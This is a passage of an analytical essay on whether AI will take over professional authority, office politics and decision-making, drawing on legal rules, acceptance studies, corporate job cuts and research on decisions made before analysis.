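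American courts have similar rules for the documents that lawyers file. The Minnesota Legislature's *Signing of Pleadings, Motions, and Other Documents* requires at least one attorney to sign each document in their own name, and the court strikes out an unsigned document unless somebody promptly corrects the omission. Richmond (2025), in the *Drake Law Review*, quotes a federal rule with nearly the same wording. Both rules let people without lawyers sign their own documents. They closely fit the authority view, because someone with no legal training may sign a filing but an AI system may not, however good its legal reasoning is.

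In England and Wales, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report from the Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body, proposed no further rules for AI-assisted statements of case, provided each bears the name of a lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. Statements of case set out each side's claims. The final report in October kept this position, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). A lawyer who relies on invented case citations can face a public reprimand, a costs order, referral to a regulator or even contempt proceedings.

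The Council is stricter about witness statements. A witness of fact would have to declare that no AI tool had generated or influenced the statement's substantive content, so that the court hears the evidence in the witness's own words. For statements of case, it matters who answers for the document, and the lawyer need not have written any of it. England's regulator for solicitors already allows a similar arrangement. Garfield Law, which the Council says could be called an AI law firm, uses an AI platform to produce simple court documents. The regulator required it to designate accountable solicitors, and a human lawyer oversees every document.

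### Whether people accept decisions from AI

Legal requirements might matter less than what people will accept. Two large reviews in 2025 combined experiments on how people respond to AI. Both report results as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled two decades of experiments on consumers, with 76,142 participants, and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). They argue that this aversion depends strongly on context, is changing fast, and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

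*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) explains more of the variation, using 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred a human (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan gives sales forecasting as an example of a task where people favour AI. In the merger, the director might welcome an AI forecast of lost customers, but the southern manager, whose office is at stake, would probably want a person to hear him out.

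People may also want AI to enforce rules but not to make them. In one study in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 participants rated their preference for AI. The average was 46.9 among those asked about checking compliance with moral standards and 34.5 among those asked about making moral decisions, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Participants often said they accepted AI for compliance because it has no ulterior motives, and wanted a human for decisions because each moral situation is unique.

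Receiving bad news from an AI is different from choosing one as an adviser. For *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a workplace in the video game Minecraft. Their 382 workers had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe, and after each round a manager rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced and paid them accordingly. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI manager that followed rules written by people paid 18 cents, about 40 percent less, and the researchers detected no loss of motivation or perceived fairness.

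In this setting, workers under human managers felt unfairly treated when they got a lower rating than they had given themselves. This reaction was much weaker under the rule-based AI, perhaps because people don't suspect software of disrespecting them. In another group, human managers gave the ratings after seeing the AI's recommendations, and workers minded low ratings about as much as they did under human managers working without the AI.

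Workers were less tolerant of another AI manager, which was trained on crowdworkers' assessments of gameplay videos and paid 11 cents. Both fairness ratings and motivation fell. Dong and colleagues don't know whether this was because of the size of the cut or the way the system judged people. Their workers were mostly young men, spent about 40 minutes on the job and couldn't talk to one another, so nobody could organise a protest. A salesperson who loses an office after ten years has more reason to object, and more colleagues who could join in.

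The best evidence from a real workplace comes from hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants to interviews with human recruiters or AI voice agents. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer. Chicago Booth reports that they were also 17 percent more likely to be at work after 30 days, and that about 80 percent of applicants given a choice picked the AI interviewer. Applicants evidently didn't mind being interviewed by an AI, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would have accepted rejection by one, since the firm never gave the AI that power.

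### What employers let AI agents approve

The hiring firm split the work at the decision, and other employers and researchers are looking for general rules about where to split it. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), written by researchers at the bank Santander's AI lab, proposes a protocol for financial services, though it isn't official bank policy. The protocol scores each role between 0 and 1 on four risks: losing tacit knowledge, becoming less resilient, getting into trouble with regulators and damaging trust. A score of 0.7 or more on any of them rules out full automation. If the regulatory risk is too high, AI executes and a human supervises, as in the paper's example of a British loan-approval role, which scores about 0.85. If the risk to trust is too high, AI assists and a human decides, as in its example of a bank-branch adviser, who scores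 about 0.90.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues chose the weights by consensus inside the lab, so the scores are only as good as those judgements. Another weakness is that the protocol doesn't consider whether a legally required supervisor ever changes a decision. It issues a warning when automated steps take up at least 80 percent of a process's working time, unless regulation requires a human in the process. In one example, a loan process with five automated steps triggers the warning. When a human has to supervise the underwriting step, the automated share drops to exactly 80 percent, which still meets the threshold, but the legal requirement cancels the warning.

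*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting how much an AI system may decide as evidence about it accumulates. Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, in which the subordinate goes ahead without asking and the boss may stop the project later at some cost. The furniture company might let an agent refund customers up to £200 without approval. A manager would rarely bother to reverse a £150 refund, so within that limit the agent would have real authority and something close to formal authority.

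### What would count as authority having moved

The rules could change, but the British ones have recently moved towards requiring more humans. The 2006 Act introduced the requirements for a human director and for an individual auditor's signature, and section 156A will go further if it comes fully into force. Preferences could also change in either direction. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that acceptance fell between two waves of a survey, which is some evidence against the idea that people get used to AI decisions.

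Formal authority moves to a system when its decisions bind people and no person has the right to reverse them. Giving a system the authority of a company board might require a change in the law, but giving it authority over refunds would require only a line in the company's rules. Someone would still have to bear the losses from its mistakes, but the company could do so without naming an individual, as companies already do for many mistakes their staff make.

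Real authority could move to machines much sooner than formal authority, with people still signing every document. A person's name can make a document acceptable even if that person did little of the work, and companies sometimes hire consultants for a similar reason. The rules on signatures also don't limit how many documents one person may sign. The authority view is therefore a good argument that somebody will remain responsible, but a weaker argument that this person will decide much.

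A company could test whether its approvers have real or only formal authority. Suppose a manager approves 98 of every 100 proposals from an AI system. The company could slip in ten proposals with serious mistakes that a careful reader would find. If she stops nine, she probably has real authority despite her high approval rate, but if she stops none, her authority is only formal, at least over matters where those mistakes count. The company could also compare how much decisions change when it replaces the manager and when it replaces the system or its instructions. If they change a lot in one case and hardly at all in the other, that shows whether the manager or the system controls them.

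A shift in authority might show up in office politics without any test. If the southern manager stops calling the head of finance before meetings and starts calling the person who writes the AI system's instructions, he has probably noticed the shift.

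## The view that AI will take these parts over or make them unnecessary

The furniture company could try to give an AI system everything the analyst knows about its southern manager, or it could reorganise so that there is no southern manager to deal with. People who think office politics and tacit knowledge offer little lasting protection from automation usually have one of these routes in mind. Either could happen without the other, so they need different evidence. For example, a firm could need much less persuading even if no machine ever learned to persuade.

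### Tacit knowledge as unrecorded behaviour

The blogger Anand stayed five nights in a hotel where his key card wouldn't open his door. Each night a bellboy jiggled the same card and the door opened, but Anand never learned to do it himself. He thought AI couldn't pick up the skill either, until he asked Anthropic's model Claude and learned that opening locks is one of the most studied problems in robotics. Anand concluded that "Tacit is just un-instrumented". The bellboy can't describe the movement, but a sensor on his hand could record it, and engineers could train a machine on the recordings.

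Offices already record much of how work gets done. Messages, calendars, drafts, recorded meetings and logs of what people do on their screens show how an experienced person handled a situation and often what happened next. Suppose the furniture company's records contain 400 occasions when somebody gave the southern manager bad news. A system could compare the times he accepted it with the times he rang the head of finance, and find that he takes it better by phone and before the monthly figures come out. The system could learn this without an explanation, which perhaps nobody at the company could give.

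Nobody would have to write a note for two readers or guess what an outsider needs to hear, either. A system could also copy what works without an explanation of why it works, as the laser builders did.

The argument can also extend to collective knowledge. Recordings would let a system learn from what colleagues praise, ignore and laugh at in every meeting, while a new employee sees only the few meetings she attends. She would still have the general apprenticeship that Collins and Thorne think a model lacks, though training on an enormous amount of human writing may partly substitute for it.

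How much of this works depends on experiments in extracting expertise and on how much workers let employers record them. Anand adds that better recording isn't enough, because a system also has to find out which behaviour worked. He sorts tasks by what an attempt costs and by how quickly and clearly the result shows. Reconciling accounts is cheap to attempt and easy to check, so he expects firms to automate it. A bid for a large customer ends in a clear win or loss but takes months, so he suggests rehearsing against simulated buyers. He would leave mergers, succession and senior appointments to people, because attempts are expensive and the results are slow and vague.

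The company has 400 examples of bad news but will merge its offices only once. Two years later, people may still disagree about whether the merger or a weak market caused northern sales to fall.

### The garbage can and the bitter lesson

A system may not need to understand how an office works at all. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, explored this possibility in 2025 in *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, which contrasts a theory of organisations with a lesson from AI research.

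According to the garbage-can model, organisations often make decisions when particular problems, solutions and decision makers happen to come together, rather than by deliberately comparing alternatives. At the furniture company, the IT department may have wanted a single customer database for years, and the southern office's lease may run out just as the director needs to show savings. The merger then solves several people's problems at once, though nobody set out to find the best way of organising sales.

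Mollick illustrates the mess with Ruthanne Huising's research on employees who mapped how their company actually worked. They found duplicated effort and processes whose output nobody used. The chief executive put his head on the table when a manager walked him through the map. Mollick warns against taking the model too far, since structures and procedures matter, but he thinks it explains why companies find AI hard to adopt. Traditional automation needs clear rules, so companies spend months mapping their processes first.

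The bitter lesson, from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that general methods with more computing power have repeatedly overtaken programs built on human expertise. In chess, programmers wrote in advice such as controlling the centre of the board. Deep Blue, the first computer to beat the world's best player, used some of this knowledge but also searched 200 million positions a second. In 2017 Google's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human strategy, and surpassed people. According to Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, Sutton also warned that researchers resist this lesson.

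Mollick asked two AI agents for the same chart of chess ratings. Developers had built one, Manus, with hundreds of lines of instructions on how to work, including how to make a to-do list. OpenAI had trained the other, ChatGPT agent, by rewarding good final results. ChatGPT agent found more credible sources and produced a working spreadsheet, while Manus's spreadsheet had errors. A single request is little evidence of which agent was better. Mollick's main point was that improving Manus would take more careful work by hand, while improving ChatGPT agent would take only more chips and examples.

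If the same holds for companies, the chief executive need not have despaired. He could define what a good sales report or customer conversation looks like, train a system to produce it, and let the system work out how to do so despite the company's disorder. Mollick left open whether this would work. By March 2026, Insight Partners' *The jagged frontier of generative AI* (2026), an investment firm's summary of a conversation with him, listed the arrival of the bitter lesson in business as a key takeaway.

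The comparison with chess fits deliverables well but decisions less well. Everybody agrees who won a game of chess, and AlphaZero could play as many games as its training required. In the merger, the head of finance might measure success by the rent saved and the southern manager by the customers kept, so they would lobby over the definition of success instead. The director has the authority to impose a definition, but she would then be doing the political part of the work herself. An organisational consultant commenting on Mollick's essay made a similar objection, that goals such as trust and participation are hard to measure and often conflict.

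### Why a smaller firm has less to agree on

The argument for rebuilding firms starts from the number of people who have to agree. In a group of n people, the number of possible pairs is:

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

If AI lets four people produce what ten used to, the firm has 60 percent fewer staff but 87 percent fewer pairs of people to keep aligned, because ten people form 45 pairs and four form 6. If each pair needs half an hour a week to stay aligned, the time each person spends on this falls from four and a half hours a week to an hour and a half.

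The firm also loses some of its politics, because six fewer people have a budget or a team to defend and software that drafts reports doesn't compete for resources. A firm could also change the work so that it needs less of what machines do badly, as Amazon did with its warehouse robots.

Real offices never keep all 45 pairs aligned, so the formula gives an upper limit. Ten people who report to one manager have only ten links to maintain. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, and Roelof Botha, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, build their case in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* (2026) on this way that managers simplify communication. They argue that hierarchy has been a way of routing information since the Roman army, which grouped soldiers in eights, eighties and larger units because one leader can manage only about three to eight people. Extra layers let an organisation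 grow but slow the flow of information.

Dorsey and Botha would replace the permanent layer of middle managers with a "company world model", a continuously updated picture of what staff are building, what is blocked and where the money goes. Block's staff work remotely, so their discussions, plans and code already exist as records for AI to read. The company would keep specialists, coaches who develop people while still building things themselves, and people who each own a problem for a limited time. One of these problem owners might have 90 days to stop merchants in some market from leaving, with full authority to take staff from other teams. Dorsey and Botha acknowledge that the model can't yet perceive trust or "the feeling in a room", and they leave ethical and very high-stakes decisions to people.

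The proposal relies heavily on the assumption that managers exist mainly to pass on information. If two people with 90-day problems both want the lending team in March, and both have full authority to take it and can see the same facts, somebody still has to decide who waits. The blogger cutlefish makes a related criticism in *TBM 414*, that Dorsey takes legitimacy for granted and avoids the question of who holds power once the system has all the information.

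Dorsey and Botha blame the trouble that Zappos, Valve and Spotify had with flatter structures on the lack of a technology that could replace hierarchy in routing information. If those firms struggled with disputes instead, a better picture of the company would help less.

### Firms that have cut staff or managers

Block has gone furthest among the large firms that credit AI for job cuts. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, published in February 2026, Dorsey announced a cut from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000, saying that a much smaller team using Block's own AI tools could do more and do it better. *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reports that in August he said Block was shipping products faster and that other businesses could copy the strategy.

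Block has kept growing. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) reports that third-quarter gross profit rose 22 percent from a year earlier, to $3.23 billion, and adjusted operating income rose 92 percent, to $923 million. It attributes the profit increase almost entirely to Cash App's lending. Block's own figures for the year before support that. Gross profit rose by about $570 million and adjusted operating income by about $440 million, so the costs deducted between the two rose despite the much smaller payroll, partly because losses on loans and transactions rose 66 percent.

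That is decent evidence that a payments company can lose two-fifths of its staff and keep operating for three quarters, but weaker evidence that AI now does the coordinating those people did. Gross profit was growing 24 percent in the quarter before the cuts, and Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that Block had been restructuring since 2024, while its share price lagged. Some of the 4,000 may have been doing unnecessary work.

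Meta has partly reversed its cuts to management. Tronco (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* that the company laid off about 8,000 people in May 2026, a tenth of its workforce, and that the layoffs hit managers disproportionately. It also moved roughly 7,000 employees into a new AI engineering division. By September, Meta was asking some of that division's staff, who had no one reporting to them, whether they would like to be managers again. Meta had also pushed managers into non-managerial jobs in 2023, before AI agents could do much, so having fewer managers doesn't necessarily mean that AI has replaced them.

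*Amex slashes 5% as it strips out management layers* (Sellers, 2026) describes cuts at American Express in October 2026, after a record quarter. The finance chief explained that the organisation chart has to change before the automation does. The company is betting on what AI will be able to do, so the cuts aren't yet evidence that AI can do it.

*AI-related job cuts resurge in November* (Alexis, 2026) reports that US employers attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI between January and November 2026, using data from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. That was about 21 percent of all cuts and 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025. The figures depend on the reasons employers give, and investing in AI sounds better to shareholders than having hired too many people. All these cases concern existing firms that shrank. A new firm that employs four people where it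 would otherwise have hired ten would be a cleaner test, because it has no old departments to fight over.

### Forecasts and what has happened since

The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025).

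In June 2026 American unemployment was 4.2 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports an analysis by Peter McCrory of Anthropic. McCrory found that unemployment had not worsened for workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, compared with other workers, though hiring of young people had weakened in the exposed jobs. The Journal, an Irish news site, describes a study with a similar pattern. Junior staff numbers at American firms adopting AI fell 7.7 percent within six quarters, more through slower hiring than layoffs.

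Amodei has since wavered. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will do the remaining 10 percent and become perhaps ten times as productive. In June he argued that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. Job losses so far are nowhere near the scale he forecast in 2025, but most of the forecast period remains. The forecast also has little bearing on office politics. Entry-level staff usually have the least local knowledge and the least standing, so half of their jobs could disappear without AI learning how to handle the southern manager.

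In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft made the bolder forecast that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of people who work at a computer within 12 to 18 months. His examples included project managers, whose work is largely coordination. The columnist Sarah O'Connor, in The Straits Times' *A meeting a day keeps the robots away* (2026), called the prediction profoundly incorrect but useful. Dorsey predicted in his February letter that most companies would reach his conclusion and make similar changes within a year. Flattening is already common by one measure. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry in which about 41 percent of employees said that their companies had trimmed management layers in the past year, though few of those companies can have cut as deeply as Block.

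### Who is still outside the rebuilt firm

A firm can dismiss its southern manager but not its customers, regulators or suppliers. Suppose the ten-person firm also has 30 outside parties to keep satisfied. It then has 45 internal pairs and 30 outside relationships, 75 in all. Cutting the staff to four leaves 6 internal pairs and the same 30 outside relationships, 36 in all. The total falls by about half, compared with 87 percent for the internal pairs alone. Each employee now looks after seven or eight outside relationships instead of three, and most of the remaining work is with people the firm can't reorganise.

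Workers report many such limits. In a 2025 survey by SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, more than 60 percent of jobs had at least one nontechnical barrier to automation, most often that clients preferred a person. Ladner (2025), in *Reality Check*, estimates that 15.1 percent of American jobs are at least half automated, but that only 6 percent of all jobs are both that automated and free of such barriers. Workers may overstate how much their clients want to see them, and Ladner expects some of these preferences to fade. Customers and suppliers may also start using AI agents, which would leave both sides with less talking to do. Regulators will probably change more slowly.

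More output can also create more to agree on. A caption to O'Connor's Irish Times column *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) suggests that AI could increase the need for coordination and decisions by raising some forms of output. If every pair has to discuss every proposal, ten people with two proposals a month have 90 discussions. Cutting the group to four reduces that to 12, but the saving disappears if output rises seven and a half times, to 15 proposals a month. A firm that uses AI to do the same work with fewer people keeps the saving, but one that uses it to launch many more products may not, unless it also lets people launch things without asking one another.

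Successful firms don't seem to spend less time reaching agreement. A study of meetings summarised by The Living Library found that they take up 12 percent of work hours on average, and that high-paying, high-revenue firms devote more resources to them even though their employees' time costs more. Those firms may do more complicated work. But staff in firms with many meetings reported learning more on the job, and contact with senior colleagues was associated with faster wage growth. A firm that reorganises to need fewer meetings may therefore lose one of the ways its remaining staff learn what nobody has written down.

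## How often decisions are settled before the analysis

AI systems have taken over analysis faster than the other parts of professional work, so it matters how often decisions depend on analysis. If the furniture company's sales director had already decided to merge her two offices when she asked for a report, a system that wrote the report in a minute would save the analyst some work but wouldn't change the outcome.

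### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that a decision was settled before the analysis can mean three things. The weakest is that someone already had a preference. A director might want a merger before anyone has compared it with the alternatives, but still be willing to change her mind. The second is that somebody shaped the analysis to fit the preference, for example by omitting from the model the customers who would go elsewhere. The strongest is that no analysis could have changed the outcome, so the merger would have gone ahead even if an honest report had shown that the company would lose half its southern customers.

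None of these claims implies the others. A director who prefers the merger can still drop the plan after reading an honest report. The southern manager can distort the figures for a director who has no preference. Analysis may also have no effect on the outcome even if nobody has made a choice, for instance if the southern office's landlord refuses to renew the lease.

The claim that no analysis could have mattered is the hardest to test. Suppose a company's managers start with a preferred option in 60 of 100 decisions, the analysis supports that option in 50 of those, and all 50 go ahead. These 50 decisions look the same whether the managers followed the analysis or ignored it. Only the other ten, where the analysis contradicts the managers' preference, could show whether the analysis had any influence, but companies rarely record what their managers wanted beforehand.

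### How often a preferred option comes first

The most detailed count comes from *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999), which covers 356 decisions. Paul Nutt, a professor of management sciences at Ohio State University, collected them over two decades from medium-sized and large organisations in the United States and Canada, including companies, government agencies and non-profit hospitals. The decisions included new products, equipment purchases, pricing and 35 reorganisations, such as mergers.

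A top executive suggested each decision for the study, and Nutt interviewed the manager responsible and another person who knew about it. He asked each separately what steps people had taken, wrote a summary, and had them correct it until it agreed with what they remembered. Two people other than the manager told him whether the organisation had put the decision to use, and he checked again two years after it first did so.

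Nutt then sorted the cases by how managers had set the direction. Some managers started from a ready-made idea, while others studied a problem and inferred a remedy from it. Others set an objective, such as lower costs, and left open how to reach it. In what Nutt calls an intervention, the manager showed key people that performance was worse than in respected organisations, then suggested ways to improve it.

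| How managers set the direction | Decisions | Share of all decisions | Still in use after two years, at least in part | In full use after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made idea | 131 | 37% | 56% | 42% |
| Analysis of a problem | 92 | 26% | 55% | 44% |
| Objective | 107 | 30% | 70% | 58% |
| Intervention | 26 | 7% | 96% | 92% |

The 37 percent that started from a ready-made idea come closest to matching the claim that a preferred option existed first. In one, another company offered an air-conditioning manufacturer a licence to sell a solar heat pump in exchange for developing the pump's heat wheel. The chief executive accepted, and nobody checked whether the pump would increase sales. Engineers searched for eight years without finding a suitable material for the wheel. The chief executive didn't look for a pump without a heat wheel, or for another way to heat and cool homes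 efficiently.

Nutt also reports a larger figure, 63 percent, for imposed solutions, in which managers took up a solution early and considered no other. This overstates how often the choice came before any analysis, because it adds the 26 percent of decisions that began with the analysis of a problem to the 37 percent that began with an idea. In one case that began with a problem, staff at the Ohio Department of Claims studied a growing backlog of benefit appeals and decided to group similar claims together. The backlog kept growing until the director stumbled on a loophole in the law that had accidentally made more people eligible. The staff had looked at the backlog before choosing a remedy, but they analysed the wrong thing and stopped at their first remedy.

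Managers developed several options in fewer than one in five decisions. Even if all of those decisions had begun with an objective or an intervention, nearly half the decisions that began in these more open ways would still have ended with a single option. The success rate was 70 percent when managers developed several options, compared with 56 percent when they did not.

A manager's early commitment to an option often didn't last. Of the ready-made ideas, 44 percent were no longer in use two years later, though not necessarily because of analysis. The heat pump project ended when falling energy prices removed the reason for it. In other cases the people affected resisted. Nutt found that managers who simply announced a decision got it into full use 35 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for those who involved the people affected through a task force.

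The study's methods limit what we can conclude from these figures. Executives picked the cases, and Nutt kept only those whose participants agreed about what had happened. That probably excluded some of the most political decisions, since people who fought over a decision are likely to remember it differently. The interviews also relied on memory, and people tend to remember their own actions as more orderly than they were, which would make the share of decisions that began with a ready-made idea look too small.

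Nutt counted a decision as a success if the organisation used it. A completed merger would therefore count even if it drove away half the customers. He did find that people rated the decisions they used as more valuable. The failure rate also depends on the definition. His headline figure, that half of decisions fail, refers to those not in full use after two years. According to *Effective Decision-Making Tactics* (1998), an Ohio State University press release on 376 decisions that Nutt had compiled over nearly 20 years, 37 percent failed because the organisation never put them to use. This figure is unrelated to the 37 percent that began with a ready-made idea.

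Managers who impose an idea may also face harder decisions, or be worse managers, which could explain their low success rate. *Investigating the success of decision making processes* (Nutt, 2008) partly addresses this by analysing 202 decisions. Setting a direction and then looking for options, which Nutt calls discovery, was more successful than imposing an idea, whatever the decision's urgency, importance, resources or initial support. He also describes two mixed cases, both less successful than discovery. Some managers begin an open search but abandon it when an opportunity turns up, so the decision is settled partway through. Others impose an idea, see it fail and look for a replacement, so they evidently could still change course.

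Nutt's other publications don't provide independent confirmation. *Why Decisions Fail* (Nutt, 2002) covers 400 decisions, which seem to come from the same growing collection. The article *Making Strategic Choices* (Nutt, 2002) compares the methods managers used to choose against a model that recommends analysis for some decisions and judgement, bargaining or inspiration for others. Nearly six in ten decisions didn't follow the model. That suggests that managers often choose by the wrong method, but it doesn't show whether they had made up their minds beforehand.

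### When people shape the analysis to fit

Nutt's categories describe where a decision started, so they don't show whether anyone distorted the analysis afterwards. He reports that in nearly 40 percent of cases managers used experts' arguments to sell a decision to others. But those experts may have evaluated the option honestly before they argued for it, so the figure doesn't measure how often analysis was distorted. He also mentions managers who brought out a self-serving idea when a chance arose and mobilised resources to justify it, but doesn't say how many did so.

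The clearest example comes from *Intuition isn't a Substitute for Evidence-based Decision Making* (2009), in which Peter Tingling of Simon Fraser University's Beedie School of Business describes a financial institution that was considering an expensive system upgrade. Its analysts compared two options and recommended A. About a year later, management asked them to look again, and they recommended A again. Less than six months after that, management assembled a new group for a third evaluation. Somebody told one of its members that unless he wanted to take part in a fourth, he should make the answer B, even if that meant just replacing A with B throughout the old documents.

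*Is Decision-Based Evidence Making Necessarily Bad?* (Tingling and Brydon, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2010) appears to describe the same case. A major North American financial institution was considering a new e-mail system after two reviews had recommended staying with the existing supplier. The head of a small but profitable and influential division wanted to switch because the new system would work better with a specialised tool that only his division used. The type of institution, the two earlier reviews and the pressure to overturn them all match, so counting these as two cases would be a mistake.

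By the third evaluation, somebody clearly had a preferred option and was shaping the analysis to fit it. It is less clear whether analysis could have changed the outcome. The threat of a fourth evaluation suggests that management would not have accepted A however often analysts recommended it. But management also obtained a report in favour of B when it could simply have ordered the switch, so the first two reports may have delayed the switch by more than a year. The head of the division may also have had a good argument, that his staff needed their tool to work, which the earlier comparisons gave too little weight.

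Decisions can be settled before the analysis without anyone giving an instruction. Another analyst at the same institution thought of a creative alternative to both A and B but didn't present it because she felt management wouldn't want to hear it.

Tingling also describes a six-month study of financial and engineering companies. Participants said that they gathered and analysed information before deciding, but the researchers observed managers deciding first and then producing the evidence. Examples include choosing which employees to fire and making extensive renovations. If people's descriptions differ this much from what they do, Nutt's interviews may have recorded some decisions as more open than they were. However, Tingling doesn't say how many decisions the researchers observed, and cases this blatant are more likely to appear in an article than ordinary ones.

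People who oppose a decision can shape the evidence too. In one of Nutt's cases, a firm tried to make its departments adopt an information system that a subsidiary had developed but couldn't sell elsewhere. The chief executive offered extra budget to any department that would run it alongside its old system and compare the results. The department that took part had already decided against the new system, so it fed the system false data and cited the resulting malfunctions as proof that the design was faulty. The firm eventually gave up on the system.

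Analysis can also favour an earlier choice without anyone cheating. *Organizations as Action Generators* (Starbuck, 1983) describes Facit, a Swedish company whose top managers thought of it as a maker of mechanical calculators, although it also made typewriters and office furniture. When electronic calculators appeared in the 1960s, the managers relied on the information the company usually collected and concluded that customers would switch slowly. They had no procedure for gathering information from people buying electronic calculators. Demand for the mechanical ones collapsed, and the managers closed typewriter and furniture factories to save the calculator factories. After a larger firm bought Facit, its new managers found that demand for typewriters was at least three times what the company could produce.

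An AI system or an honest analyst working from Facit's records would probably have made the same mistake. The managers' earlier commitment to mechanical calculators had determined which customers the company asked, even though they hadn't told anybody what to conclude.

### When good evidence changes nothing

In an online experiment reported in *Mimetic Isomorphism and Technology Evaluation* (Tingling and Parent, 2002), 348 senior technology and business decision makers chose between competing technologies. They tended to select an inferior technology if they learned that competitors had selected it. Tingling and Parent suggest that product evaluations may be more ornamental than substantive. But a competitor's choice is also evidence. As Tingling and Parent point out, a buyer whose technology fails in the market can face an expensive conversion later, so it can be sensible to choose a slightly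 worse product that everybody else will support. The participants also weren't spending their own company's money.

A better test would start with good evidence and check years later whether the organisation had acted on it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) did this for 30 American cities that had worked with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses findings from psychology to improve government communications. In a typical trial, a city sent a reworded letter about an unpaid fine to randomly chosen residents and compared their payment rate with that of residents who got the usual letter. The average trial raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15 percent.

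Starting in March 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues spent a year asking what had happened after 73 trials run in cities between 2015 and 2019, and they got an answer for every one. Conditions for using the results were unusually good. City staff had helped design the letters being tested and had dealt with legal and political objections before the trials began. The changes were cheap, and the trials took place in the cities that would use the results.

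The cities had adopted a tested message after 20 of the 73 trials, or 27 percent. They did so after 30 percent of the trials with a statistically significant improvement and 25 percent of those where the best message did no better than the usual practice. The adoption rate was 17 percent for the third of trials with the smallest effects and 38 percent for the third with the largest, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

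Adoption depended most on whether the city had already been sending the communication before the trial. The city adopted new wording for an existing communication in 14 of 21 cases (67 percent), but adopted a letter or e-mail the team had created for the trial in only 6 of 52 (12 percent). DellaVigna and colleagues had asked people to predict the results. Academics and staff of teams like this one expected a gap of 11 percentage points rather than 55, and government workers expected 22.

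In these results, strong evidence often changed nothing, but the pattern doesn't suggest that officials had made a choice beforehand and were protecting it. After trials of a new communication, the cities that didn't adopt the tested version sent nothing, whereas an official who already preferred a different message would have sent that one. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to inertia. A city has to decide first whether to send anything and then what to write. If it already sends a reminder every year, somebody has the job of sending it, and changing the wording takes little effort. If it doesn't, nobody has that job once the trial ends.

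Evidence mattered much more where the routine already existed. Cities adopted nine of the ten messages that had produced a significant improvement, but only five of the eleven that hadn't. The exact rates are uncertain with so few trials, and the size of the effect mattered less clearly than its statistical significance. Still, officials who had fixed the wording in advance wouldn't behave this way.

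DellaVigna and colleagues considered other explanations for the gap. The cost of printing and postage couldn't explain it, because the gap was almost the same for e-mails and other online messages. Differences in competence between city governments couldn't explain it either, because the gap remained when they compared trials within the same city. Officials also hadn't forgotten the evidence. In 14 of the 15 cases where staff recalled the results, they recalled them correctly.

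Strong beliefs are harder to rule out. In a model that DellaVigna and colleagues fitted to the data, an official weighs the trial result against an earlier belief, as the sales director weighed the southern manager's workload estimate against her own expectation. The result gets more weight when the official was less sure beforehand and when the trial was more precise. They estimated that officials expected an average improvement of 0.4 percentage points before seeing the result, and gave a trial of typical precision a weight of about 0.13 out of 1. A trial that found an improvement of 5 points would then raise the official's estimate only to about 1 point. Such an official would be almost as hard to persuade as one who had decided in advance.

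The estimate of the old belief is very imprecise, and strong beliefs don't easily explain the gap between old and new communications. Officials who took the trouble to set up a new letter for a trial were probably more optimistic about it than those who reworded an old one, so they should have been more likely to keep it.

DellaVigna and colleagues also asked officials what would help them adopt successful messages. Officials put a higher priority from decision-makers at the top of the list, and stronger evidence and reminders at the bottom. If the trial results held up over time, the cities gained an average of 0.89 percentage points from the trials, but would have gained 2.70 if they had adopted every successful message.

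The economist Jason Collins (not the sociologist Harry Collins) offers a more cynical explanation in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* (2024). He suggests that running trials lets a city say it is doing science, while using the results is dull work. This explains the neglect of new letters just as well as inertia does. It explains less well why cities followed the evidence so closely when a letter already existed, since rewording an old letter is also dull.

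The low adoption rate isn't unique to American cities. Other studies that DellaVigna and colleagues list found rates from zero to about half. A car rental firm in the United States adopted a tested pricing change at none of ten sites. In Pakistan, 14 percent of football makers who received evidence about a more efficient production method adopted it on a substantial scale. In China, 54 percent of 633 policies that the government tried in some regions later became national. These figures measure how often people take up an innovation, but not how often somebody had already decided against it.

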